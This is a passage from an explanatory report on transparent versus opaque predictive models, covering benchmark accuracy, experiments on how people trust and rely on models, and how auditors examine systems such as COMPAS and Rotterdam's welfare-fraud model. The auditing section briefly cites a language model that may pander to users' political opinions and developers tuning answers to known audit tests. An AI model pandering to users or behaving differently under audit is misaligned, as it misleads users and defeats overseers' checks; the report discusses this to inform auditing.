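| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| LimiX-2 | 1,948 | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,400 | 19.0% | 10.2% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | 1,254 | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | 988 | 32.1% | 38.7% |

Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a model could get a high rating by winning every time by a tiny margin. Improvability is the percentage by which a model's error would fall if the best entry for each dataset replaced it, averaged over the datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 − AUC. In the cardiovascular study, the explainable boosting machine had an error of 0.157 and TabICL had 0.156, so the explainable boosting machine's improvability was about 0.6%. The benchmark's average for classification is 22.1%. Reducing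 the error by that much would raise an AUC of 0.843 to about 0.878.

The figure slightly overstates what a bank could gain, because it uses the best model for each dataset, chosen after the results were known. But LimiX-2 alone comes within 4.1% of those best models, so most of the gain is available from a single model. Another error makes the figure understate the gain. The tuned entries for CatBoost, the explainable boosting machine and the linear model are each weighted combinations of several versions. A combination of explainable boosting machines is harder to read than a single one, and with only one tuned setting, the explainable boosting machine's Elo drops from 1,254 to 1,220.

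In the classification column, CatBoost improves only a little on the explainable boosting machine, and most of the gain comes from moving from CatBoost to the foundation models. A bank that chooses a conventional tree ensemble over an additive model therefore gives up readability for a small average improvement. To get the large improvement, it has to use a foundation model, which is newer and even less readable. The partly transparent networks of Miftachov and colleagues performed about as well as existing foundation models, which suggests that a bank could get some of this accuracy and still show applicants the past cases behind a prediction.

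The 51 datasets all suit a random split into training and test cases, whereas a lender trains on past applicants and predicts for future ones. Cheng and colleagues also report results from the BeyondArena benchmark, which includes tests on later periods and on new groups of cases. On its 98 classification datasets, tuned linear models had an improvability of 31.0% and Kumo-Tabular had 9.7%. Opaque models therefore kept a large lead over linear ones under harder conditions, but the 41 methods listed include no explainable boosting machine, so the results do not show how additive models would do.

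The accuracy gap between transparent and opaque models varies widely across datasets, and averages hide this. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a model for finding the members of every class without too many false identifications. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, another boosted tree ensemble, scored 0.716. On another, they scored 0.358 and 0.974. A decision tree reached 0.932 on that dataset, so most of the gap came from using a linear model where the pattern was not linear. But a tree can be accurate because it has thousands of end points, and the score does not show whether anyone could read it. On a third dataset, both transparent methods scored well below XGBoost, with 0.448 for the tree and 0.224 for logistic regression against 0.638.

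These results are consistent with Rudin's claim that a trade-off is not inevitable, but they weaken the stronger claim that the choice of method usually makes little difference when the features are meaningful. In 2019 the best opaque models for tabular data were mostly tree ensembles, and additive models are still fairly close to those in accuracy.

### Images, sound and free text

Each column in a table already means something, so a transparent model only has to combine the columns. A photograph consists of millions of pixels that mean nothing on their own, and a sound recording has the same problem. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm greatly affects performance on such data, and that deep learning has major advantages there.

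For images, the practical comparison is therefore between opaque and partly transparent models. Rudin reports that prototype networks, which compare parts of a picture with stored examples, have been about as accurate as the opaque networks from which her colleagues built them. People can read the comparisons but not the calculation of similarity, so this result does not show that a fully transparent model could match an opaque one on images. Readable language models have so far fallen further behind opaque ones in performance.

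Free text can sometimes be turned into a table that a transparent model can use. The New York project drew on free-text trouble tickets, and a bank could turn a loan officer's notes into features such as "mentions loss of job". If a language model rather than a person reads the notes and fills in the features, the table is readable but the step that produced it is opaque, as in a concept bottleneck network. The transparent model also loses any information the features leave out, which an opaque model that reads the notes directly can still use.

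### Wrong decisions per 100,000

Each percentage point of accuracy is 1,000 decisions in 100,000. If the Florida results held for 100,000 defendants, the CORELS lists would be wrong about 33,500 of them and COMPAS about 34,000.

AUC measures how well a model ranks people, but the number of errors also depends on the cut-off for flagging someone. The cardiovascular study set the cut-off so that each model would find about 85% of the people who had had a heart attack. In 100,000 people like those in the survey, 5,680 have had a heart attack. At the published error rates, the explainable boosting machine would miss about 860 of them and wrongly flag about 30,300 of the others. XGBoost, which had the same AUC, would miss about six more people and wrongly flag the same number. By comparison, retraining the same model on a different split of the data could easily change the number of misses by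 45.

CatBoost's AUC was higher by 0.0009. If the scores of people with and without a past heart attack follow two bell curves of equal width, CatBoost would wrongly flag about 180 fewer people in 100,000 while finding just as many past heart attacks. With an AUC of 0.878, which matches the benchmark's average improvability, it would wrongly flag about 7,000 fewer. The smaller reduction would be hard to notice in a clinic, but the larger one would spare nearly a quarter of the people who would otherwise face unnecessary tests.

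Two models with the same accuracy can still give many people different decisions. Suppose a points score and a tree ensemble each make 20,000 wrong decisions about 100,000 loan applicants, and 15,000 of those mistakes involve the same applicants. Each model is then wrong about 5,000 applicants whom the other gets right. If the bank switched models, its accuracy would stay the same, but 10,000 applicants would get a different decision.

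## Do people trust transparent models more, and do they rely on them well?

People tend to say they trust an AI system slightly more if they find it explainable, but there is little evidence that they make better decisions with a transparent model. In the largest experiments on the question, people who could see a model's formula were often worse at correcting its biggest errors than people who couldn't.

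### Trust in reasoning and trust in a record

Studies of stated trust and studies of behaviour can produce different results. For example, a loan officer can say in a survey that she trusts the points score and still override it in half her cases.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Alon Jacovi and colleagues say that a person trusts a model when she expects it to keep to some contract, stated or assumed, and stands to lose if it doesn't. For the officer, the contract might be that applicants with higher scores default more often. Her trust can be warranted by the model's reasoning, if she has read the five lines of the points table and found that they make sense, or by its behaviour, if she knows that last year's defaults matched the score's predictions. Only the first requires a model she can read. Whether a good record alone can justify using an opaque model is a separate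 dispute.

### What people say about explainable systems

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218). Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust. If both follow bell curves, about 56 of every 100 people in the upper half for explainability would also be in the upper half for trust, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

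The studies' results vary widely around the average, and about 78% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. The estimated spread implies that the true correlation in most settings lies between 0.01 and 0.38, so explainability may make almost no difference in one setting and a noticeable one in another.

The meta-analysis doesn't answer the question for transparent models in particular. Only 25 of the 90 studies used them, while 30 used post-hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME, and Atf and Lewis don't report a separate correlation for either group. The correlation also can't show which way the influence runs, since people who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand. The paper reports the correlation inconsistently, giving it as 0.194 in some places and calling it "moderate" in one passage and "weak" in another. It is weak by the scale the paper cites.

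Trust can also come from something other than the model. Atf and Lewis describe a Vienna project where residents helped design a tool that showed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of its calculations, but they trusted the tool mainly because it was built by researchers rather than a company seeking profit.

### Choosing between accuracy and transparency

When surveys ask only whether explainability matters, people clearly say it does. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people who were not experts in AI. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was that an AI be explainable in each of 20 real applications, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 out of 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising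 photographs. Representative samples in the United States and Britain gave average ratings of about 3.7. People cared more about explainability when the stakes were high, and when the AI allocated something scarce, such as vaccines.

However, when participants had to trade accuracy for explainability, they put accuracy first, and did so under the same conditions of high stakes and scarcity. A person who calls explainability extremely important for a medical AI may therefore still choose an opaque one if it makes fewer mistakes.

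How much people value explainability also depends on what is being decided. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy for healthcare decisions, but in other areas they valued explainability at least as much, partly because an explanation gives people a chance to learn and improve their prospects.

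Hunsicker, König and Langer found a similar pattern with a larger sample in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025). They asked 468 people to imagine choosing a system for an organisation. System A was fully transparent and 75% accurate, B was partly transparent and 85% accurate, and C was opaque and 95% accurate. The odds of preferring accuracy were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. Under their fitted model for one version of the task, 41% of people would choose the opaque system for medicine and 27% for credit scoring. Across the whole sample, choices were balanced almost exactly around system B.

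High stakes can't fully explain the difference, since decisions about prison sentences and jobs have high stakes too. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people don't expect to follow medical reasoning even from a doctor, so they feel they lose less by giving up that understanding.

These participants faced a much harsher choice than many lenders do. Choosing the transparent system over the opaque one meant accepting five times as many errors, whereas in the cardiovascular survey the transparent model and the best opaque one performed almost equally well. The participants' answers show how people weigh transparency against a large loss of accuracy, so we can't tell from them how many people would pick the transparent model if it were just as accurate.

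In the same experiment, the wording of performance figures affected how much trust people reported. Hunsicker and colleagues gave some participants the systems' accuracy rate ("95%") and others the equivalent error rate ("5%"). Those who read about accuracy reported more trust in the system they had chosen, by about 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The wording made no significant difference to which system people chose.

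### Following a formula that people can see

To measure how transparency affects behaviour, an experiment has to change what people can see of a model while keeping its predictions the same. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 people recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the selling prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model.

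Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area and maintenance fee. People who were given a model also saw its predicted price. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and the screen either showed its weights or presented it as a black box. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers chose flats for which both models gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000, with one exception among the unusual flats at the end. A fifth group in the first experiment had no model.

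The 1,250 people in the first experiment practised on ten flats and learned the true price of each. Then, for each of twelve new flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two were unusual one-bedroom flats. One had two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers invented, had three, so the model priced it $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom.

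People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so transparency helped them understand it. But on the ten ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although they rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

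On ordinary flats, people with any version of the model did better than people without one, but worse than the model alone. They would have done better by following it more closely, because they replaced more of its good answers than its bad ones.

For the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than those who couldn't. Their estimates were worse, even though the formula showed exactly why the price was too high. For the flat with two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved away from the model's price.

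Participants might have been unfamiliar with New York prices, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten to match typical American homes. The main results were the same. In both experiments, people judging ordinary flats did worst with the visible eight-feature model. They found its output hard to predict, strayed furthest from it and made the largest errors. Its formula had eight weights, including a negative one for the total number of rooms, and seems to have confused people more than it helped them.

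### First estimates and warnings

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they heard anything about a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This made it possible to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and ends at $1.1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. Again, people gave no more weight to the visible two-feature model than to the eight-feature black box. Calling the black box a "human expert" made no difference either. But this time, people who saw the model's weights corrected the price of the odd flats just as well as those who didn't.

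Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two explanations for the change. The first was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who knew the formula had guessed the prediction accurately, so the number on their screen was far too high. Those with the black box tended to guess lower than the model's actual prediction, because they assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants saw their own first estimate instead.

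The second explanation was information overload, meaning that people busy with the weights failed to notice that a one-bedroom flat had three bathrooms. Making a first estimate without the model would have led them to look at the flat properly. The third experiment couldn't separate the two explanations, because it both changed the number on the screen and made people examine the flats first.

The fourth experiment removed the possible anchor by no longer asking participants to guess the model's prediction. All 800 participants had the two-feature model, and half saw a red warning next to the odd flats that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who could see the weights again corrected the model less than those who could not. Anchoring on a guess is therefore not needed to produce the effect, although it may have added to it earlier. With the warning,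 people corrected the model more, and the visible and hidden versions no longer differed significantly. The groups' results were practically identical for one of the two odd flats, but a small difference may remain for the other, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

The results suggest that people failed to notice what was odd about the flats, but "overload" may be the wrong name for this, since two weights are not much information. If quantity were to blame, people shown eight weights should have been worse at correcting the prices of the odd flats than people shown two, but in the earlier experiments they were not clearly worse. Perhaps the formula drew attention to bathrooms and floor area, the only things it used, and away from the bedrooms. People may also have found a high price more convincing when they could see where it came from. None of the four experiments tests these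 possibilities directly.

A bank that uses a transparent score could apply both remedies by asking its officers for a judgement before they see the score and flagging applications with unusual combinations of features. The researchers also suggest hiding the formula until a user asks for it, but didn't test this.

### A points score against an explained neural network

Those experiments compared a visible model with a hidden one. Many lenders instead choose between a transparent model and an opaque model with an explanation attached. John-Mathews (2021) compared these two options in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*. He asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a 26-month loan of €1,500. One group got no explanation. Another got the points table of a logistic regression. The other two were told that a neural network had made the decision,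 and got either Shapley values for it or counterfactuals for the amount and length of the loan. The two models were about equally accurate.

Participants first rated how well they understood the algorithm, whether they would know how to change their application, and whether they could predict the result for another one. They then answered two test questions on each point. The table gives the average ratings out of 7 and, in brackets, the average number of correct answers out of 2:

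| | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the decision | 4.06 (1.06) | 4.90 (1.36) | 4.45 (1.52) | 3.98 (1.16) |
| Changing the application | 3.97 (0.49) | 4.84 (1.36) | 4.46 (0.55) | 4.86 (1.05) |
| Predicting other cases | 3.93 (0.78) | 5.02 (1.22) | 4.31 (0.80) | 4.36 (0.56) |

People shown Shapley values did best on the questions about which features had counted for or against them, which is what Shapley values report. They also felt better able to change their application than people with no explanation, but tested no better at it. People shown counterfactuals felt better able to predict other cases than people with no explanation, but did worse at it. With the points table, people's ratings of their own ability and their test scores both rose on all three tasks.

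The baseline for changing an application was low because one of the correct answers was to ask for a larger loan of €3,500, which few people would guess. The points table and the counterfactuals showed this, but Shapley values don't show what would happen if the amount were different.

This experiment is the best direct evidence that people understand more from a transparent model than from an explained opaque one. However, part of the difference comes from how much information each group received, because the points table described the whole model and the explanations covered a single decision. John-Mathews also asked about trust, but his table of results has no figures for it, so the experiment can't show whether people trusted the points score more. It also can't show whether they would have relied on it better, because participants only imagined being refused and didn't have to decide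 whether to follow or overrule the algorithm.

### Adding explanations to an opaque model

Other experiments keep the opaque model and vary only what accompanies it, so they test explanations and not transparent models.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group got no explanation, one got importance scores for each feature, one got counterfactuals with exact values, and one got counterfactuals with a range for each feature. Only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group with no explanation. When participants later chose between their own estimate and the AI's, only the group with ranges chose the AI significantly more often, and this effect vanished when the researchers hid three of the ten features. None of the explanations made people better at predicting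 the AI's estimates. People generally made larger errors on their own, so relying more on the AI made sense on average, but this doesn't show that they overrode it at the right moments.

Telling people about a model's weaknesses may do more to help them trust it appropriately than explaining its decisions. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 British adults judged 15 predictions about whether a patch of skin was cancerous. Everyone saw the same kind of display, with a risk score, a reliability score and a map of the important pixels, but the introductions differed. One warned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a great deal. Only this warning reliably affected how well people's trust matched the system's performance, and only in their ratings of single predictions. Practice didn't steadily improve the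 match. Participants also had trouble distinguishing their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or its accuracy, which is a reason for caution about questionnaires that ask about all three.

Extra information can also make people trust a model they should reject. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the American bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and that everyone else will pass. Predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the model's accuracy of 93.7% is less impressive than it sounds.

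The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. The second group also saw statistics about its accuracy. The third group saw all of this, along with charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. Everything on the screen was correct, but none of it helped people judge whether the model was fair.

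The group with the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with about 70% for the other two. When the model was wrong, they followed it in 89% of cases, compared with 75%. They also reported more trust than the group with the least information. Nobody in any group worked out the rule, but 12 of the 28 people in the group with the least information wrote that something might be wrong with how the model treated race or gender. That share was lower in the groups that saw more.

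Correll and colleagues think that the extra information either reassured people or numbed them, so that they stopped trying to understand. Their design doesn't separate the two. Some of the answers fit reassurance better, since people with the most information were more satisfied with the explanation and fewer of them said something important was missing. In the experiments with flats, by contrast, the clearest evidence is that people overlooked an odd case, and showing them the formula had little effect on their confidence. Similar behaviour may therefore have different causes. A warning about unusual cases would do little for people who feel reassured, because they don't think they are missing anything.

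The bar-exam model is about as simple as a model can be. One sentence would have revealed its rule, but no group saw that sentence. The experiment shows the danger of surrounding a hidden rule with true but irrelevant facts, and is not evidence against showing people the rule itself.

### Sleep specialists and a "white box"

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which eight experienced professional sleep scorers looked for arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in overnight recordings from a German hospital. An AI suggested where arousals began, either as a "black box" or as a "white box". On a scale from 1 to 10, the scorers rated their trust in the white box at 8.8 on average and in the black box at 7.3. They rated their confidence in their own unaided work at 8.4.

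Both versions used the same deep neural network, so the white box was not a transparent model. It added a post-hoc explanation of which signals mattered, a curve showing the network's confidence at each moment, and the threshold above which the network reported an arousal. The scorers found the confidence curve about as helpful as the explanations of single events. The study therefore shows that eight professionals preferred an opaque model with all three additions to one without them, but it doesn't show how much of the extra trust came from the explanations.

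Kraft and colleagues also report that the white box improved performance by 30% when scorers used the AI to check work they had already done. They measured performance by F1, which falls with missed events and false alarms, and divided each result by the score of the AI working alone:

| When the AI helped | Version | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | Black box | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
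| From the start | White box | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| As a later check | Black box | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| As a later check | White box | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The 30% is the increase in the ratio of the scorers' results to the AI's, from 0.69 to 0.90. The scorers' results rose by only about 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59, and most of the remaining gain comes from the AI's lower score on the white-box recording. When the AI helped from the start, the scorers did slightly worse with the white box. Dividing by the AI's score is a reasonable way to allow for differences between recordings, but each row of the table uses only one patient's recording, the same one for all eight scorers, so nobody can separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recording.

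The result also depends on who decides what counts as an arousal. These figures use the hospital's own annotations as the standard, and Kraft and colleagues trained the network on those annotations. When the standard was a consensus that included the scorers' own unaided work, AI help did not improve their scoring on average. They found more real events but also accepted more false ones. The scorers disagreed with one another so much that neither standard is reliable.

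In several cases, what the scorers said did not match what they did. One believed that the white box made the work much faster, but took about twice as long with it when checking earlier work. Another said that the AI had marked 95% of the arousals correctly, but only 62% of its suggestions matched the hospital's annotations in the two recordings that the scorers checked. This scorer accepted most of the suggestions and had more false alarms than any other scorer, which Kraft and colleagues call misplaced trust.

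### From volunteers to trained staff

Most of the participants in these experiments were volunteers who spent less than an hour on a task they had never done before, for a few dollars and with nothing at stake. A loan officer who uses the same score every day would soon know its weights by heart, and she has seen enough applications to recognise a strange one without a red warning. Even volunteers can absorb a short formula quickly. In a pilot for the third experiment with flats, people who had seen the two-feature formula began to make first estimates close to the model's prediction before seeing it. With more practice, the weights might stop distracting people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that results could differ for experts, for other kinds of model and in fields such as medicine.

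However, expertise doesn't remove the gap between stated and actual reliance. Besides reporting on their own eight scorers, Kraft and colleagues describe an earlier study in which clinicians said they were sceptical of an AI's advice but relied on it anyway. In another, by Gaube and colleagues, explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experienced ones. In a third, by Prinster and colleagues, radiologists became more accurate and more willing to accept the AI's advice when the explanation pointed to features of the image than when it compared the image with typical examples. They were largely unaware of being influenced.

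These studies looked at explanations of an AI's advice, and they make it likely that professionals, too, will misjudge how much they rely on a system. None of them tested whether professionals also overlook odd cases when they can see a model's formula, so it would be a mistake to tell a bank that showing its officers the points table will make them careless.

The volunteers also read the formula only while working through one flat after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had read it beforehand, with time to think about it. They saw at once that it put an unreasonable price on extra bathrooms, so they knew which flats it would misprice.

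## Is a transparent model easier to audit?

Unlike the volunteers in the experiments with flats, an auditor usually has time to study a model before looking at individual cases. If the model is transparent, she can find out which features affect its decisions and check any one of them. Transparency helps much less with finding out which groups a system's mistakes harm most, because that requires records of what happened to people.

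An audit is a structured check of a decision system, usually by someone who did not build it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who work for the organisation, from external auditors it hires and third parties it does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. An audit can be retrospective, examining decisions the system has already made, or prospective, testing the system before its release or on cases that have not yet come up.

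### What an auditor may want to establish

Suppose an auditor examines a bank's loan decisions. Her questions call for different kinds of evidence:

| Question | Does she need a readable model? | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the stated model the one in use? | No | A copy of the model that she can run, and records of real applications and scores |
| Which features matter? | Only for a complete answer | The model itself if it is readable, otherwise a copy that she can run many times |
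| Does the model treat groups differently? | No | Scores and group membership, and a way to run the model if she wants to isolate one trait |
| Where do the errors fall? | No | Decisions, outcomes and group membership |
| Was one decision correctly made? | Only if the applicant is to check it without help | The applicant's true details, and the model |

The auditor can check that the bank uses its published points table by drawing 1,000 past applications at random, scoring them with the table and comparing the results with the scores on file. If the bank had scored even 1% of all applications differently, the chance of finding no mismatch would be less than 1 in 20,000. She can run the same check on an ensemble of 500 trees if the bank gives her the model file.

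A model can treat groups differently in two ways. It may respond to a trait such as sex, which the auditor can test by running each application twice and changing only the recorded sex. Or it may refuse women more often because of other features, even if sex is not one of its inputs. The auditor can check for this by comparing refusal rates, which requires knowing the applicants' sex but not how the model works.

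Errors are especially hard to audit in lending because a bank learns which borrowers defaulted, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Neither a readable model nor full access to an opaque one provides this information.

An auditor can do much of an audit without reading the model, as New York City's rules for automated hiring tools show. According to Cen and Alur, the rules require an independent auditor to compare selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity every year, normally using data from the tool's actual use. The auditor may not infer a candidate's sex or race, so the comparison leaves out candidates for whom this wasn't recorded. Such an audit can show that a tool selects women at a lower rate than men, but not whether the women it rejected would have done the job well.

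A transparent model can let people check decisions about themselves. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He later found the mistake, but could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. He could have recalculated the score himself from a published points table, but would have needed an expert to run a published but opaque model for him.

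### Access and transparency

Access concerns what an auditor may see and do, while transparency concerns whether a person can understand what she sees. The two are easy to confuse because researchers describe both in terms of boxes. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access allows an auditor to submit inputs and see the outputs.
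- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer.
- White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its parameters, and allows her to retrain it.
- Outside-the-box access covers the context, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

"White box" here describes the auditor's access to a model, not whether the model is transparent. With white-box access to the tree ensemble, an auditor can inspect all 500 trees but still cannot follow how they combine. Black-box access, however, is enough to learn everything about the bank's five-line points score. Its items allow only 24 combinations of answers, so an auditor who knows the items can submit every combination.

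Most models have too many possible inputs to test them all. Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box audit's results therefore depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. Queries also don't show which part of a system caused a problem.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that may pander to its users' political opinions. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander. With white-box access, she can also test whether the model's internal numbers can be used to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If they can't, she has stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way, although they acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect. Much of their evidence concerns language models and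 image classifiers. It applies less to a loan model with a dozen named features, which an auditor can test quite thoroughly by running it.

Outside-the-box access can matter for any kind of model. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017, a formula behind Facebook's news feed weighted emotional reactions five times as heavily as likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only from a whistleblower in 2021. An early audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it.

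Cen and Alur, writing later in 2024, view black-box access more favorably than Casper and colleagues. They consider it the minimum every auditor should have, because it provides evidence about the actual system. An auditor who sees only the training data or training code cannot tell which of many possible models was produced. They also think that complete access is often unnecessary and can expose trade secrets. Auditors can also reuse a query-based test when the developer switches to a different type of model. But Cen and Alur agree that auditors can learn nothing from queries about the developers' intentions or whether the developers followed good practice.

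Researchers disagree more sharply about whether an auditor can rely on the answers to her queries. Cen and Alur write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know about the tests can change the system's answers to them. An auditor can guard against this by comparing the model she tested with records of real decisions, as with the 1,000 loan applications.

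The auditor should be just as careful with explanations from the organisation she is auditing. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) warns that an interested party can supply explanations that make a discriminatory model look fair. She can avoid depending on them by producing her own explanations from the model in use, or by reading the model if it is transparent.

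### Did COMPAS use race?

In 2016 ProPublica audited COMPAS using scores and outcomes, without access to the model. It obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched pretrial defendants' scores to their criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

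These figures come from counting, but ProPublica also fitted a linear model, a logistic regression, to the records of 6,172 defendants. The model used race, age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended to predict whether they got a medium or high score. With the other factors equal, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

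As Rudin points out, this regression is a surrogate and cannot show that COMPAS itself uses race. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, race is not one of the questions on the COMPAS form. The race term could instead reflect something the regression leaves out or represents badly.

Rudin, Wang and Coker argued that the regression represents age badly. According to the COMPAS guide for practitioners, the score falls by the same amount for every year of age. To test this, the researchers looked at the lowest scores at each age. These often belonged to people with no criminal history, so little besides age should have added to them. The decline slowed with age. The general risk score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from then to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

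The researchers then subtracted this curve from each person's score and tried to predict what was left. Adding race to the other information reduced the typical error of their most accurate method only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS probably depends on race weakly at most, after allowing for age and criminal history.

Part of their criticism is inaccurate. They say ProPublica treated the effect of age as linear, but its published regression sorts people into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A weaker objection remains. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger than white defendants, and if this is also true within the wide middle band, the race term would absorb some of the effect of age.

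Rudin and colleagues could not prove their own account of COMPAS either, because they had no data on its questions about work, education and drug use. They expected the answers to be strongly related to race, and those answers may account for much of the score. Only the designers of COMPAS could check the reconstruction.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (now called equivant), rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* lists misspecified regressions among several alleged errors in ProPublica's analysis. When Northpointe replied to Rudin and colleagues, it dismissed the description in its own guide as informal. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) objected in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the description was an equation. They also reported Northpointe's claim that COMPAS was just a logistic regression on a small set of transformed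 features. That would confirm that the model is simple but secret.

Even the number of inputs was in dispute. The often-repeated figure of more than 130 is for the whole questionnaire. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that the risk score has six inputs and that most of the other questions assess what help a person needs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questions used in the violence score. The figures of six and 26 may be compatible if the company counted groups of questions as single inputs, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

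A published, readable model would have let anyone see whether race was an input, how the score changed with age, and how much a person's answer about finding work added to it. People can already check such things in the CORELS rule list that matched COMPAS for accuracy.

### Which kind of fairness?

Publishing the formula would not have settled whether COMPAS was fair. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed ProPublica's data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and found that white and black defendants with the same rating were rearrested at similar rates. Among those rated low risk, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants were rearrested, compared with 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk. COMPAS was roughly fair by this standard but unfair by ProPublica's, which compares how often people in each group who do not reoffend get a high rating.

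If two groups reoffend at different rates, a model usually cannot make its flags equally accurate for both groups and also wrongly flag the same share of non-reoffenders in each. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 300 of 1,000 in another. A model finds 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend. In the first group, it flags 500 people, including 200 who do not reoffend, or 40% of that group's non-reoffenders. In the second, it flags 300 people, including 120 who do not reoffend, or 17% of that group's non-reoffenders.

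Reading the model doesn't remove this conflict. Rudin and colleagues found that, by ProPublica's standard, a model based only on age is as unfair as COMPAS. Such a model is about as transparent as a model can be, but people would still have to decide whether they object to unequal error rates that come from a difference in age.

### Rotterdam's opaque model

Reporters have audited two Dutch systems for selecting welfare cases to investigate, one opaque and one transparent. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) and the magazine Wired examined the opaque one, which belonged to Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to rank some 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. The model used 315 inputs and combined 500 boosted decision trees, each with up to nine questions.

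It took the reporters nearly two years to obtain the code, the list of inputs and the model file. According to Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, they got the training data by accident when the city sent charts in a file that also contained the underlying records, without names. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

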